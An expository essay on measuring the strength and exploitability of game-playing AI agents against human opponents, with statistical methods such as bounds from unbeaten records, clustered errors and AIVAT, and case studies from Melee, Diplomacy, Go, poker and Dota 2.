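When an agent has better information or cleaner inputs than its human opponent, its wins are hard to interpret because those advantages may explain them. The advantages don't weaken the evidence from its losses, but missing actions do, since the agent may have lost only because the interface didn't allow the right reply.

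### Reaction delay and action rate

The main criticism of the 2017 agent was its speed. It reacted within two frames, or 33 milliseconds, while people need over 200. Many of Captain Falcon's attacks take about 15 frames to become active. The agent could react to such an attack with about 13 frames left, but a person with an average reaction time of 250 milliseconds would have none.

Delay changes which tactics can work. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a test environment based on a simple fighting game, sorts attacks by whether a defender can always, sometimes or never react to them at a given delay. A defender has an attack's startup time to block it and its recovery time to punish a miss. A defender who can't react in time has to guess, and an opponent can learn to predict the guesses. With no delay, an agent can react to every attack at least some of the time, so it guesses less often and testers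 have fewer chances to find predictable guesses.

In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) gave a new Melee agent a delay similar to a person's. Each action it chose went into a queue, and the game carried it out a fixed number of steps later. This made learning much harder, because the agent had to choose each action without knowing the situation in which it would take effect. The researchers therefore added a network that predicted the state of the game at that moment. The agents then played "Professor Pro", the top player in the UK and 41st in the world.

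| Reaction delay | Predicts ahead | Days of training | Agent's wins | Agent's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 frames (200 ms) | no | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 frames (200 ms) | yes | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 14 frames (233 ms) | yes | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Prediction probably helped, since the agent that used it did better with less than half as much training, but six and eight games are too few to be sure. The delayed agents won 5 of 21 games in total. The 2017 agent had outscored professionals ranked as high as 16th, so much of its advantage may have come from faster reactions, although the two projects also used different training methods. The 2018 test had only one human opponent, so it is unclear whether other players would have found the agents easier or harder. A longer delay couldn't be tested because it made the prediction network too slow for live play.

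A delay doesn't limit how often an agent acts. Firoiu and colleagues calculate that an agent choosing an action on every second frame takes 1,800 actions a minute, while top professionals rarely exceed 400 even in StarCraft, a game known for fast play. DeepMind limited both AlphaStar's rate of actions and its view of the map.

Developers of Melee agents still disagree about delay. *project nabla writeup* (2022) reports that many players think an AI needs a human-like reaction time to be fair, but gives its own agent's delay as only two frames. Janati and colleagues added no delay because they wanted the strongest agent possible. Their smaller agent won 240 of 244 games against fourteen versions of Slippi-AI, Firoiu's later Melee project, all with delays of 21 or 24 frames (350 or 400 milliseconds). They haven't measured how much the difference in delay contributed to that margin. It can't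 explain all of it, because the smaller agent also won all 68 games against a Slippi-AI model without delay. Their larger agent, which also had no delay, won only 149 of 244 games against the same fourteen versions.

### Changing the rules or the agent

The 2017 agent had trained only as Captain Falcon, against Captain Falcon, on one stage. It played much worse when any of these changed. Testers who can choose other characters and stages will quickly find many weaknesses, but most will show only that the agent didn't train for those conditions. Restricting testers to the training conditions avoids this problem, but then they can't find weaknesses elsewhere.

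A small difference in rules can also affect the score. SearchBot trained under a scoring system that divides the points in a drawn game according to how much of the map each player holds. Most hosts of its online games chose a system that divides the points equally among the survivors. SearchBot scored 26.6% under the hosts' rules, but would have scored 30.9% under the rules it trained with.

Gray and colleagues kept changing SearchBot during this test. The games took place over three months, with many lasting one or two months, and the team considered it impractical to stop development for that long. They fixed serious bugs, improved the search and updated the model, so the final score is an average over several versions of the agent. If a plan had won in the first month and failed in the third, nobody could have told whether an update had removed the weakness or the plan had first worked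 by luck.

### The players and what they want

Testers need time to find a weakness. If a tester tries a new idea in every game and one idea in twenty beats the agent, the chance of finding a winning idea is 14% in three games and 83% in 35. Finding a reusable exploit, a way of winning that its finder can repeat and others can copy, is even less likely in a short test, because in practice the tester also has to notice why the idea worked and repeat it.

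Players need fewer games if they have recordings, since they can look for patterns without playing. Comparing notes also helps. If a hundred people play three games each, those who play later can start from earlier players' best ideas instead of from nothing.

It also matters whether people know they are facing a machine. People who think the opponent is human will usually play as they always do, which gives a fair picture of the agent's ordinary strength, while those who know may try tactics that would be pointless against a person, such as standing still. *FootsiesGym* suggests why such tactics can work. Its agent trained without delay did well against random play but was brittle in general, while an agent trained with a 12-frame delay did worse against random play but won nearly every game against an opponent that did nothing.

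Incentives can encourage players to experiment or discourage them from it. A professional with a prize or a reputation at stake will choose what they already do well, and a ladder player loses rating points with every failed experiment. A tester who is paid for each fault found can lose nine games to learn how to win the tenth. They may also report a trick that worked only once, so somebody has to check that it is repeatable.

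### Four formats

| Format | Who plays | Games per person | Know it's a machine? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibition match | chosen experts | a few | yes | weaknesses that take practice to find |
| Open-access test | anyone who wants to | often unlimited | yes | exploits that players keep to themselves |
| Anonymous ladder play | whoever the site pairs with the agent | usually few | usually not | what players could do if they studied the agent |
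| Recruited testers | a small selected group | set by the organisers | yes | ideas that nobody in the group has |

**Exhibition matches.** Firoiu and colleagues took their agent to two major Melee tournaments, where it played every professional who was willing. Their published results cover ten players ranked between 16th and 70th. The agent knocked them out 65 times and they knocked it out 36 times, and it had more knockouts than each of the ten. The contests were short; a tournament game ends after four knockouts, and one of the ten scores is 3–2.

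Dustin White, who plays as Gravy, lost to the agent 8–5. He called it "godlike" in Quartz's *A Super Smash Bros playing AI has taught itself how to stomp* and wasn't sure anyone could beat it. But another player found that crouching at the edge of the stage could beat it, because the agent stopped attacking and eventually fell off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suspect that the agent had never encountered this tactic, because it had trained only against old copies of itself.

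An automated learner had already found something similar against the game's built-in opponent. It stood at the edge and let the opponent start a two-part attack. The first part hit, but the second missed and carried the opponent off the stage. Nobody had told the learner to try this, and it took a small loss to get a larger reward.

Firoiu and colleagues later trained six networks, each playing a different character, against one another. These didn't show the odd behaviour, and new networks trained to play against them found no comparable trick. The team "tentatively" declared the weakness resolved, but their evidence was that automated searches had failed, and a person had found the original weakness.

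**Open-access tests.** Open access gives players more time to practise a trick and share it. OpenAI briefly let anyone play its Dota 2 agent in 2019. In *Slippi-AI*, Firoiu (username vladfi1) describes a much smaller version of this, in which he occasionally let viewers of his Twitch channel play his newer Melee agent over the internet. He was reluctant to release the trained agents because people might use them to cheat in online matches, but he later released them, as the fourteen versions in the tests by Janati and colleagues show.

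A released agent is the easiest kind to study, since anyone can play it in private for as long as they like. But the developer doesn't see those games and depends on players to report what they find. If the developer hosts the games, they get a complete record but fewer attempts. Either way the players are volunteers, so the agent may do well only because the strongest players weren't interested.

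**Anonymous play on a public ladder.** A ladder is an online ranking that pairs players and adjusts their ratings after each game. It gives researchers many opponents at little cost, if the site allows bots. Slippi Online, where people play Melee over the internet, bans them, and Janati and colleagues tell users not to run their agents there.

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games against six opponents each on webdiplomacy.net, a popular Diplomacy site with its own ranking. It won 16 games, drew 43 and lost 57, for a score of 26.6%. The average score in a seven-player game is 14.3%. SearchBot's rating put it 17th of 901 players.

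The agent used several accounts, and its opponents didn't know which player was the program, so they had little chance to study it. Gray and colleagues warn that a good score against a population of players doesn't show how that population might adapt. If an agent is very strong, others may copy its style, which gives players a reason to work out how to beat that style. An agent with a serious weakness could therefore do well at first and badly later.

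The recorded games contain signs of weakness. SearchBot sometimes kept attacking other players when it needed to join them in stopping a leader from winning. This happened partly because it considered only a sample of the possible orders, and late in the game the sample sometimes contained none that would prevent the loss. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed some of the games and gave the agent 9 out of 10 for one and 3 out of 10 for another, in which it kept switching targets as Italy. An opponent who had read his comments could have planned around these habits.

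Ladder ratings can be hard to interpret. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) entered agents on the ranked ladders for early versions of the game on Pokémon Showdown, a site for Pokémon battles. It compared them with 14,022 active usernames, which represent fewer people because players often use several names. During part of the test, a tournament required top players to open new accounts, which start with low ratings regardless of skill, and ratings at the top of one ladder fell sharply. This also hurt the agents' ratings there, for reasons unrelated to how they played.

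The agent in *PokaiTrainer* (2026) played 150 best-of-three sets on the site, split evenly between two new accounts, and won 89 of them (59%). Its opponents had an average rating of about 1,320. Under the Elo formula, that win rate corresponds to a rating about 66 points higher, which is consistent with the 1,350 to 1,400 range where both accounts settled. The same win rate against the site's best players would have indicated a much stronger agent.

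*PokaiTrainer* also found that the agent's win rate didn't fall over the course of a set, so its opponents weren't learning to beat it within two or three games. Sets on the ladder were too short to show what players would have learned in thirty games. The agent also played 83 private challenges, which players chose to enter, and won 64% of those games. These challenges were closer to an open-access test.

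Some ladder players do come back many times. The Generals.io agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games during its main test, and a longer record includes 256 games against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever. The agent won 189 of those. A series that long is a much harder test than a short match, but we can't tell from the total whether Mithraaaa's 67 wins were spread evenly or came mostly towards the end, as one would expect from a player who had found a reusable exploit.

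*VGC-Bench* (2025) recruited three players for repeated matches against its Pokémon agent. The agent won all five games against the intermediate player, two of five against the advanced player, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. But after enough games in a row, strong players adapted and beat it. They noticed that it played worse in certain situations, which a ladder rating wouldn't have shown.

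The three human players couldn't establish how severe the agent's weakness was. *VGC-Bench* also trained automated exploiters against its strongest agent at each of four team pool sizes, and after three million steps each exploiter won about 100% of its games.

Gray and colleagues recruited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses in three agents. In each game, one of them played against six copies of the same agent. Between them, they played 35 games against each agent. They scored 39.1% against an older agent, 22.5% against SearchBot without its search and 5.7% against the full SearchBot, where an even share is 14.3%. They played the full SearchBot last, after plenty of practice against its predecessors. It ran at its quick setting, which should have made it easier to beat.

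An automated exploiter couldn't practise against SearchBot because the agent needed at least a minute per turn. Gray and colleagues instead trained an exploiter against a fast imitation of SearchBot, and the exploiter scored at least 42%. They expect the real agent to be much harder to exploit, but only Moore and Fried tested SearchBot itself.

Gray and colleagues conclude from the 5.7% average that expert humans can't exploit SearchBot. But Moore and Fried scored 40% with France and nothing with the other six countries. They played each country only five times, so it's unclear whether they found a weakness in how SearchBot plays against France or were just lucky.

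## What a set of human games can prove

Moore and Fried's 40% win rate with France comes from only two wins in five games. If two wins fall at random among 35 games, five for each country, both go to the same country 12% of the time (4 chances in 34). Luck is therefore a reasonable explanation, and only more games as France could have ruled it out.

### Bounds from games without a loss

Suppose an agent wins all 60 of its games against people, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Master did against professional Go players. An agent that loses a share p of its games gets through n of them unbeaten with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the loss rate is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

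$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 games, that gives 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of games gives nearly the same answer when there are more than about 30 games.

| Games played, none lost | 95% upper bound on the loss rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, which puts it in the first row. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) accept that one such match shows great skill but "does not prove a broad understanding" of what human players can try.

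The bound also applies only to opponents like the ones who played. Suppose one player in a thousand knows an exploit that wins every time, and nobody else can beat the agent at all. There is a 94% chance that a random sample of sixty players includes nobody who knows the exploit, and the agent finishes unbeaten. The 4.9% bound is still correct, since the agent's average loss rate is 0.1%, but it doesn't hold against players who know the exploit and win every game.

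### The totals from OpenAI Five's public event

OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one Dota agent but didn't know how vulnerable OpenAI Five was to such strategies, so it let anyone play OpenAI Five for four days. According to Berner and colleagues, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, and OpenAI Five lost 42, or 0.58%. If the games were independent, the 95% interval for its loss rate would be about 0.4% to 0.8%.

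The agent's 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Without those, it lost 42 of 4,117 games, or 1.0%. Berner and colleagues count them as wins because people often quit when they were losing, sometimes straight after a bad draft of heroes, though a few probably quit for technical or personal reasons. Counting them all as wins assumes that the humans would have lost every one. Leaving them out assumes in effect that the humans would have won them as often as the games they finished, which is probably too generous. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* pairs 4,075 wins, which excludes the abandoned games, with the 99.4% win rate that includes them.

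For anyone planning a test, the number of teams that won is more useful than the number of games. Twenty-nine teams beat the agent at least once, which is 0.9% of those that played. If each invited team has the same chance q of being able to win, then k teams include at least one winner with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With q = 29/3,193, a group of five teams has a 4.5% chance of including a winner. The chance rises to 17% with 20 teams, about 50% with 76, and 95% with 329. An exhibition match against a handful of teams will therefore usually miss a weakness that about 1 team in 110 can find.

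The calculation assumes that teams are independent and no different from those at the event, and neither assumption is quite true. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told GamesBeat that the Dota community had worked together to catalogue the agent's weaknesses, so some teams had help that invited strangers wouldn't have. But organisers usually invite professionals, who are more likely to win than the average volunteer. Teams at the event averaged just over two games each, and longer play would probably have raised the 0.9%.

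A win isn't always a reusable exploit, either, since a team may simply have played well on the day. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of the 42 games. If that's right, the other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. (Engadget also reports that three other teams won three games in a row. That would bring the total to at least 44, so the published figures can't all be correct.)

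If the ten-win team was the only one with a reusable exploit, q falls to 1 in 3,193. Five invited teams would then have a 0.16% chance of including such a team, and it would take about 9,600 teams to reach a 95% chance. These figures are very rough, because finding one such team among 3,193 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 570 to 1 in 126,000.

### Why an average hides a repeatable exploit

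Let f be the share of games in which somebody uses an exploit, r the agent's loss rate in those games, and b its loss rate in all the others. Its overall loss rate is

$$L = f r + (1 - f) b$$

Suppose an agent loses 0.5% of ordinary games and every game in which the opponent uses a particular exploit. If people use the exploit in one game in a thousand, the agent loses 0.6% of its games overall, compared with 0.5% for an agent without the weakness. Just measuring the loss rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take more than 20,000 games, and even then the extra losses might come from a few strong players rather than the exploit.

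If the exploit becomes public and half of all players adopt it, the same frozen agent loses about 50% of its games. Exploitability, by contrast, depends on how the agent performs against the most damaging strategy available, however rarely anyone uses it.

### One player's games are not independent

The usual error bar for a win rate assumes that the games are independent. Thirty games by one tester aren't independent, because the same person brings the same skill and ideas to all of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, addresses this problem in tests of language models, where several questions may concern the same passage. The remedy is to group related results and compute a clustered standard error, which on one reading test was three times as large as the ordinary standard error.

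The same method works for games grouped by player. Let s be the agent's result in a game (1 for a loss, 0 otherwise), s̄ the average over all n games, and c a player. In compact form, Miller's formula is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Suppose 20 testers play 30 games each. Nineteen never win, and one wins 18 times, so the agent loses 18 of 600 games, or 3%. The ordinary standard error is 0.7 percentage points, but clustering by tester raises it to 2.9. For estimating the average loss rate, the 600 games give about as much information as 34 independent ones. Another 20 testers might easily include nobody who could beat the agent, or three people who could.

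Grouping corrects the error bar but doesn't account for the order of the games. A tester who loses 25 games and then wins five has a win rate of 17%. If the five wins fell at random among the 30 games, the chance of them all coming at the end would be about 1 in 142,500. The tester has almost certainly learned something, and their win rate is now probably much higher than 17%.

Agents that adapt during a match raise the same difficulty. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had language models play poker in blocks of 100 hands, and each model could read the full record of its block. Because one hand could influence the next, the paper's error bars were calculated by resampling whole blocks instead of single hands.

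### Testing a suspected exploit

A tester who wins with an odd plan has only a hypothesis that the plan works, and needs new games to confirm it. Someone who tries 20 worthless ideas, each with a 5% chance of winning anyway, will win with at least one 64% of the time. The figures from the OpenAI Five event show a related bias. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. That figure probably overstates how well those teams would have done in new games, because only teams that had won were counted.

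Before the test, the tester should therefore write down a fixed plan, including what to do when the agent departs from the expected replies, and decide how many games to play. The agent must stay frozen at the same settings throughout. The tester should count every attempt, including those in which they made a mistake, and also play a set of ordinary games to measure how often they win without the plan.

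Fifteen wins in 20 replays put the recipe's success rate between about 53% and 89%. Seventy-five wins in 100 narrow that to between 66% and 82%. Twenty games are enough to show that a plan works against an agent that almost never loses, but too few to compare two similar plans. The replays also have to differ. If the agent always makes the same move in a given position and the tester repeats the same moves, every replay is the same game, so a thousand wins are no more evidence than one. Changing the opening or switching sides avoids this.

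An automated exploiter can easily play many games under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues froze their trained opponent and ran about a thousand games at each of several settings. The opponent won all 1,048 games against a KataGo that had a fix for an earlier exploit and played without search, which puts KataGo's chance of winning such a game below 0.3%. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, the opponent won 1,007 of 1,052. After the developer added positions from the exploit to KataGo's training, the same opponent won 118 of 2,000 games against a later network without search.

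Having other people try an exploit shows whether it depends on the skill of the person who found it. Human experts learned the KataGo exploit and won with it consistently without a computer's help. In this exploit, the cyclic attack, a player lets KataGo form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring before KataGo defends it. A later exploit was harder to copy. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a person who carefully set up the required shapes but failed many times before winning once, against a version of KataGo that examined 512 positions per move. That win shows that a person can use the exploit, but not how often it would work, and the many failures suggest that the written description left out something important.

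### Duplicate matches

Cards and dice add another source of error, because a player can win by luck. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of poker that researchers use most, results vary by about 13 big blinds a hand. Five big blinds per 100 hands is a substantial edge, but measuring a player's average to within that amount takes about 259,000 hands.

A duplicate match cancels part of the luck by dealing the same cards twice, with the players' seats swapped. In an example from *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015), a person with two aces wins $5,000 from a program holding two kings, which looks like good play. With the hands reversed, the program wins $10,000 from another person. The program has won more with the same cards, leaving the humans down $5,000 overall.

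A program can play both halves of a match if nothing carries over from one to the other. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) describes how the organisers of the Annual Computer Poker Competition replayed each deck with the seats swapped and reset the chips after every hand. A person would remember the cards, so a human player needs a partner to play the other half. In the contest that Ganzfried describes, four professionals played in two pairs, with the members of each pair in different rooms.

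How much mirroring helps depends on the game. *Seeding for Success* (2025) compared 1,000 ordinary games with 500 mirrored pairs. In poker, mirroring cut the variance per game from 0.249 to 0.113, so fewer than half as many games would give the same precision. It made little difference in the other tabletop games in the study, where the shuffle had less effect on who won.

Plenty of luck remains after the swap because the two halves soon diverge, since a player who folds never sees the cards that would have come next. The four professionals in Ganzfried's paper won by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands, but even over 80,000 hands that result was significant only at the 90% level, not at 95%.

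### AIVAT

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, go further by correcting each hand for the luck in it. The name stands for "action-informed value assessment tool". It requires the agent's policy but not the human's. The procedure is:

1. Before looking at the results, choose a value function u, which estimates what each situation is worth to the agent. It doesn't have to be accurate.
2. For every card dealt, take the average of u over all the cards that could have come, and subtract u for the card that did. A lucky card gives a negative correction and an unlucky one a positive correction.
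3. Do the same for the agent's own random choices. If it bluffs 30% of the time and the bluff happens to work, the correction removes the estimated benefit of having chosen to bluff on that occasion.
4. Replace the result of the hand with an average over all the private cards the agent could have held, weighted by how likely it was to hold them and bet as it did. The corrections use the same kind of average.
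5. Add the corrections to that average. The total is the agent's score for the hand.

For example, suppose the agent and a person have each put in 10 chips, and the last card gives the agent a 25% chance of winning. The agent's average result is −5 chips. If u is exact, the correction is −5 − 10 = −15 when the agent wins and −5 + 10 = +5 when it loses. The corrected score is −5 either way, so a single hand is enough to find the average.

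Now suppose u is wrong and values the two outcomes at +6 and −6. Their weighted average is −3, and the corrections are −9 and +3. The agent scores +1 after a winning card and −7 after a losing one. These scores are 8 chips apart instead of 20, and their weighted average is still −5. A poor value function makes the method less effective but doesn't favour either player, because the corrections always average to zero.

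The averaging in step 4 works because the person can't see the agent's cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were. Burch and colleagues use an example from Leduc poker, which is played with two jacks, two queens and two kings. The agent holds a queen, its opponent holds a king, and the shared card is a jack. The agent calls a raise and loses 5 chips. It could also have held the other queen (−5), the other jack, which makes a winning pair (+5), or the other king, which ties (0). If it would have bet the same way with all four cards, the average is −1.25 chips.

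In a million hands of no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68%. The number of hands a test needs is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so Burch and colleagues report that a test with AIVAT needs less than a tenth as many. The 259,000 hands needed above would fall to about 25,000. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that the method did even better with the poker program DeepStack, and attributes such gains to better value estimates.

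The evaluator has to choose the value function before seeing the results, or they could tune it to produce the result they want. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) tuned the value function on 10,000 published hands between the program Pluribus and 13 professionals. They could then use those same hands to "prove" that any of the 14 players had won, or that the same player had lost.

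Access to the AI's policy also makes the estimate more precise. Pluribus's raw result in those hands was a loss of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. AIVAT, which used the policy, estimated a gain of 48 with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm didn't have the policy, so they could correct only for the luck of the deal. An established method of that kind reduced the standard error only from 88 to 85.

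### Why a sharper average doesn't find weaknesses

AIVAT and duplicate matches both estimate how well an agent does against the people who played it and the strategies they used. Suppose a betting pattern wins one big blind per hand against the agent, and testers use it in one hand in 10,000. Those hands lower the agent's average by 0.01 big blinds per 100 hands. After 100,000 hands, AIVAT's standard error would be about 1.3 big blinds per 100 hands, more than a hundred times as large. If no tester uses the pattern, it doesn't affect the estimate.

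Researchers therefore need a separate search to find out how badly a program could lose. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) used duplicate matches and averaging over hidden hands to make its confidence intervals about 20% narrower. For the search, it used local best response, a shortcut designed for poker.

AIVAT is more useful once somebody has a specific strategy to test against the agent. If each test needs a tenth as many hands, a tester can check ten strategies in the time one used to take. AIVAT may save fewer hands when the strategy is unusual, because its value function usually comes from games the agent played against itself. In Leduc poker, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 99.8% when a near-perfect player faced a copy of itself, but by 75% when it faced an opponent who called or raised at random.

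## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: what public play exposed

A single team apparently caused ten of OpenAI Five's 42 losses in public play. We need developers' and players' accounts of individual games to learn what that team did and how anyone would think of doing it.

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, who gets stronger by earning gold and experience. Soldiers called creeps, which no player controls, march along three lanes past defensive towers towards the enemy base. A team wins by destroying the enemy's main building, the Ancient.

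StarCraft II is usually a one-against-one game. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army of many units. Players can see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. They choose one of three races, each with different units.

### One-on-one Dota in 2017

OpenAI started with a one-on-one version of Dota 2, also played at some tournaments, in which two heroes meet in the middle lane. A player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower.

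OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes an agent that learned mainly by self-play. It earned rewards for winning and for basic measures such as health and last hits (killing blows on creeps, which earn gold). It read the game through a programming interface designed to cover what a person can see, and it acted about as often as a person does. OpenAI restricted what it could buy, writing a few dozen item builds (the sets of equipment a hero buys) for training and picking one of them for the matches.

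In August 2017, six professionals and former professionals played the agent around the time of The International, the game's largest annual tournament.

| Date | Opponent | Agent's wins | Agent's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Blitz | 3 | 0 |
| August 7 | Pajkatt | 2 | 1 |
| August 7 | CC&C | 3 | 0 |
| August 9 | Arteezy | 10 | 0 |
| August 10 | Sumail | 6 | 0 |
| August 11 | Dendi | 2 | 0 |

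OpenAI kept training the agent between these matches, and the version that beat Dendi won 60% of its games against the previous day's version. Sumail, a leading one-on-one player, also tried the August 9 version, against which OpenAI says "he goes 2–1". That probably means he won two of three games, after losing all six against the next day's version. Nine games are too few to show how much the extra day of training helped. If he had been equally likely to beat either version, both of his wins would still have come against the older one 8% of the time.

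Pajkatt won his game by buying a magic wand unusually early. The wand stores a charge when an enemy visibly uses an ability nearby, and its owner can spend the charges to recover health. Pajkatt lured the agent into a fight that seemed to favour it, then healed himself with the wand and another item. The agent usually predicted well who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand, so it had no basis for predicting the recovery.

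OpenAI added his item build to the training list and let self-play continue. Three days later, Sumail noticed that the agent was attacking from places its opponent couldn't see. The developers then learned that an ability used out of sight gives the wand no charge. Self-play had apparently found a good answer to the wand once training included one, so the earlier weakness came from an omission in a list that people had written.

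Another fault appeared on August 9, a few hours before the match with Arteezy. The newest version was losing a lot of health in the first wave of creeps because it was baiting its opponents into attacking, which worked well against copies of itself. Further self-play taught the agent to counter the bait, but there was no time to wait for that. OpenAI instead used Monday's version for the first wave and the new version for the rest of the game, and finished combining them twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived.

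### The public booth

OpenAI also set up the agent at the tournament and invited visitors to beat it by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit.

**Creep pulling.** Creeps will chase an enemy hero who attracts their attention. A visitor could walk behind the agent's outer towers, wait where its creeps appeared, and lead each new wave away. After several waves, dozens of creeps were following the visitor around the map. The visitor's own creeps then met little resistance in the lane, and the agent's tower eventually fell without the visitor having to fight the agent.

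Self-play was unlikely to discover this tactic. An agent that tries it has to leave the lane, where the last hits are, and go deep into enemy territory. It loses gold and risks dying, and leading away a single wave isn't enough to bring down the tower. Since training also rewarded last hits and health, every early attempt would have lowered the agent's reward. The agent also didn't need to learn how to respond to creep pulling as long as none of its copies did it.

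Some visitors gained an early speed advantage by buying an orb of venom, which slows an enemy, and a wind lace, which makes its owner faster. They could then catch the agent at the start of the game and kill it once, but they still had to turn that lead into a second kill. OpenAI thought all three problems could be fixed in much the same way as the magic wand.

**Level-one kills.** A few visitors killed the agent in the opening moments by landing three to five "razes", bursts of damage, in quick succession. This took a lot of skill, so a beginner who knew exactly what to do could still have failed. OpenAI gives the successful players' ratings as 6,000 to 7,000, while 58% of Dota players are below 3,000.

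OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of human wins, so we can't say how reliable any of these methods was. The visitors may also have had an easier opponent than Sumail did. Irpan writes in a blog post about OpenAI's later Dota matches that the booth ran an older version of the agent. Sumail had called the agent "unbeatable" after losing to it 6–0. The visitors' wins don't prove him wrong about the version he played, but OpenAI presents the exploits as qualifying his verdict.

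### OpenAI Five's matches against professionals

For the full game, OpenAI used five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. Berner and colleagues describe a training process that addressed some of the earlier gaps. The agent played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Training varied the heroes on each team and their starting strength. It also removed items at random from the usual builds and inserted others that people often buy for the same hero. This generalized the repair made after Pajkatt's win, because the agent could practise against an item without first losing to it.

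The rules still excluded much of Dota. By 2019, players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and they couldn't use some items that let one player control several units. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25 heroes. The agent played the added heroes at about the 95th percentile of human players, but it wasn't improving fast enough to be ready for professionals. Hand-written scripts also handled some tasks for the agent, including buying items, choosing which abilities to improve and directing the courier, a unit that carries items to the heroes.

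The agent's reactions were close to human speed. Dota runs at 30 frames a second, and the agent received new information every fourth frame. The game advanced another four frames while the network computed its response. The agent therefore took five to eight frames to react to an event, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 milliseconds for people in controlled tests, and they suspect that people are slower during a real game. The agent also received all its information at once, while a person has to click around the map and open menus to get it.

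Berner and colleagues list its main matches from August 2018 onwards as follows.

| Date | Opponent | Agent's wins | Agent's losses | How the teams got their heroes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Five commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 | draft; audience chose the agent's heroes in game three |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 | draft |
| August 22–23, 2018 | paiN Gaming; a team of Chinese stars | 0 | 2 | set in advance |
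| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 | two set in advance, one draft |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 | one set in advance, one draft, two with identical teams |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 | draft, reversed in one game |
| April 13, 2019 | OG | 2 | 0 | draft |

In a draft, the teams take turns choosing heroes. OpenAI Five used its network to estimate its chance of winning with each possible pair of line-ups, then chose the hero whose worst-case estimate was highest. OpenAI (2018) reports that on August 5 the network estimated a 95% chance of winning after the first draft and 76.2% after the second, and the agent won both games. For the third game, the audience deliberately gave the agent a bad team. Its estimated chance of winning started at 2.9% and rose as high as 17%, and it lost after 36 minutes.

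The third game is weak evidence of a fault in the agent's play, because the audience had given it a losing line-up before the game began. The agent's estimates came from games against copies of itself, so a 2.9% chance of winning meant that the line-up would probably lose to an equally good player with the better heroes. Testing whether the agent played those heroes badly would have required giving the same line-up to a strong human team.

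The two losses at The International are more informative. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Less than a week before the first game, OpenAI had begun training the agent under the normal courier rule, which gives each team one courier that the enemy can kill. Until then, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, which kept bringing healing items, so the agent's heroes could attack almost without a break.

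OpenAI didn't think the courier change caused the losses. The agent had already lost two of three games to Team Secret two weeks earlier, when the old couriers were still in use, which supports that view.

Berner and colleagues describe a weakness that fits these results better. Earlier versions of the agent preferred large group fights to gathering resources for later. They won quickly when the fights went well, but fell behind and couldn't recover when opponents avoided early fights. In August 2018, the agent's three wins all ended in less than 25 minutes, when the human team gave up, while its five losses all lasted more than 35 minutes. This suggests that surviving the opening was a large part of beating this agent, though it doesn't prove that every winning team deliberately avoided fights.

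OpenAI then trained the agent for much longer. OpenAI (2019) reports that it used eight times as much computing power and that the final version won 99.9% of games against the version that lost at The International. Berner and colleagues report that the final agent also learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind. It won all twelve of its listed games from October 2018 to April 2019, including two against OG, the reigning world champions. That record is still consistent with a loss rate of up to 22% against similar teams.

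After the match, OG team member Johan "N0tail" Sundstein told The Register (2019) that the team had felt sure of winning the first game and had wanted to split up the agent's heroes and exploit their flaws. About five minutes into that game, OG killed three of the agent's heroes in quick succession, and the agent's estimate of its chance of winning fell. By the 18th minute, the agent had killed three of OG's heroes and its estimate was 95%. The second game lasted only 21 minutes.

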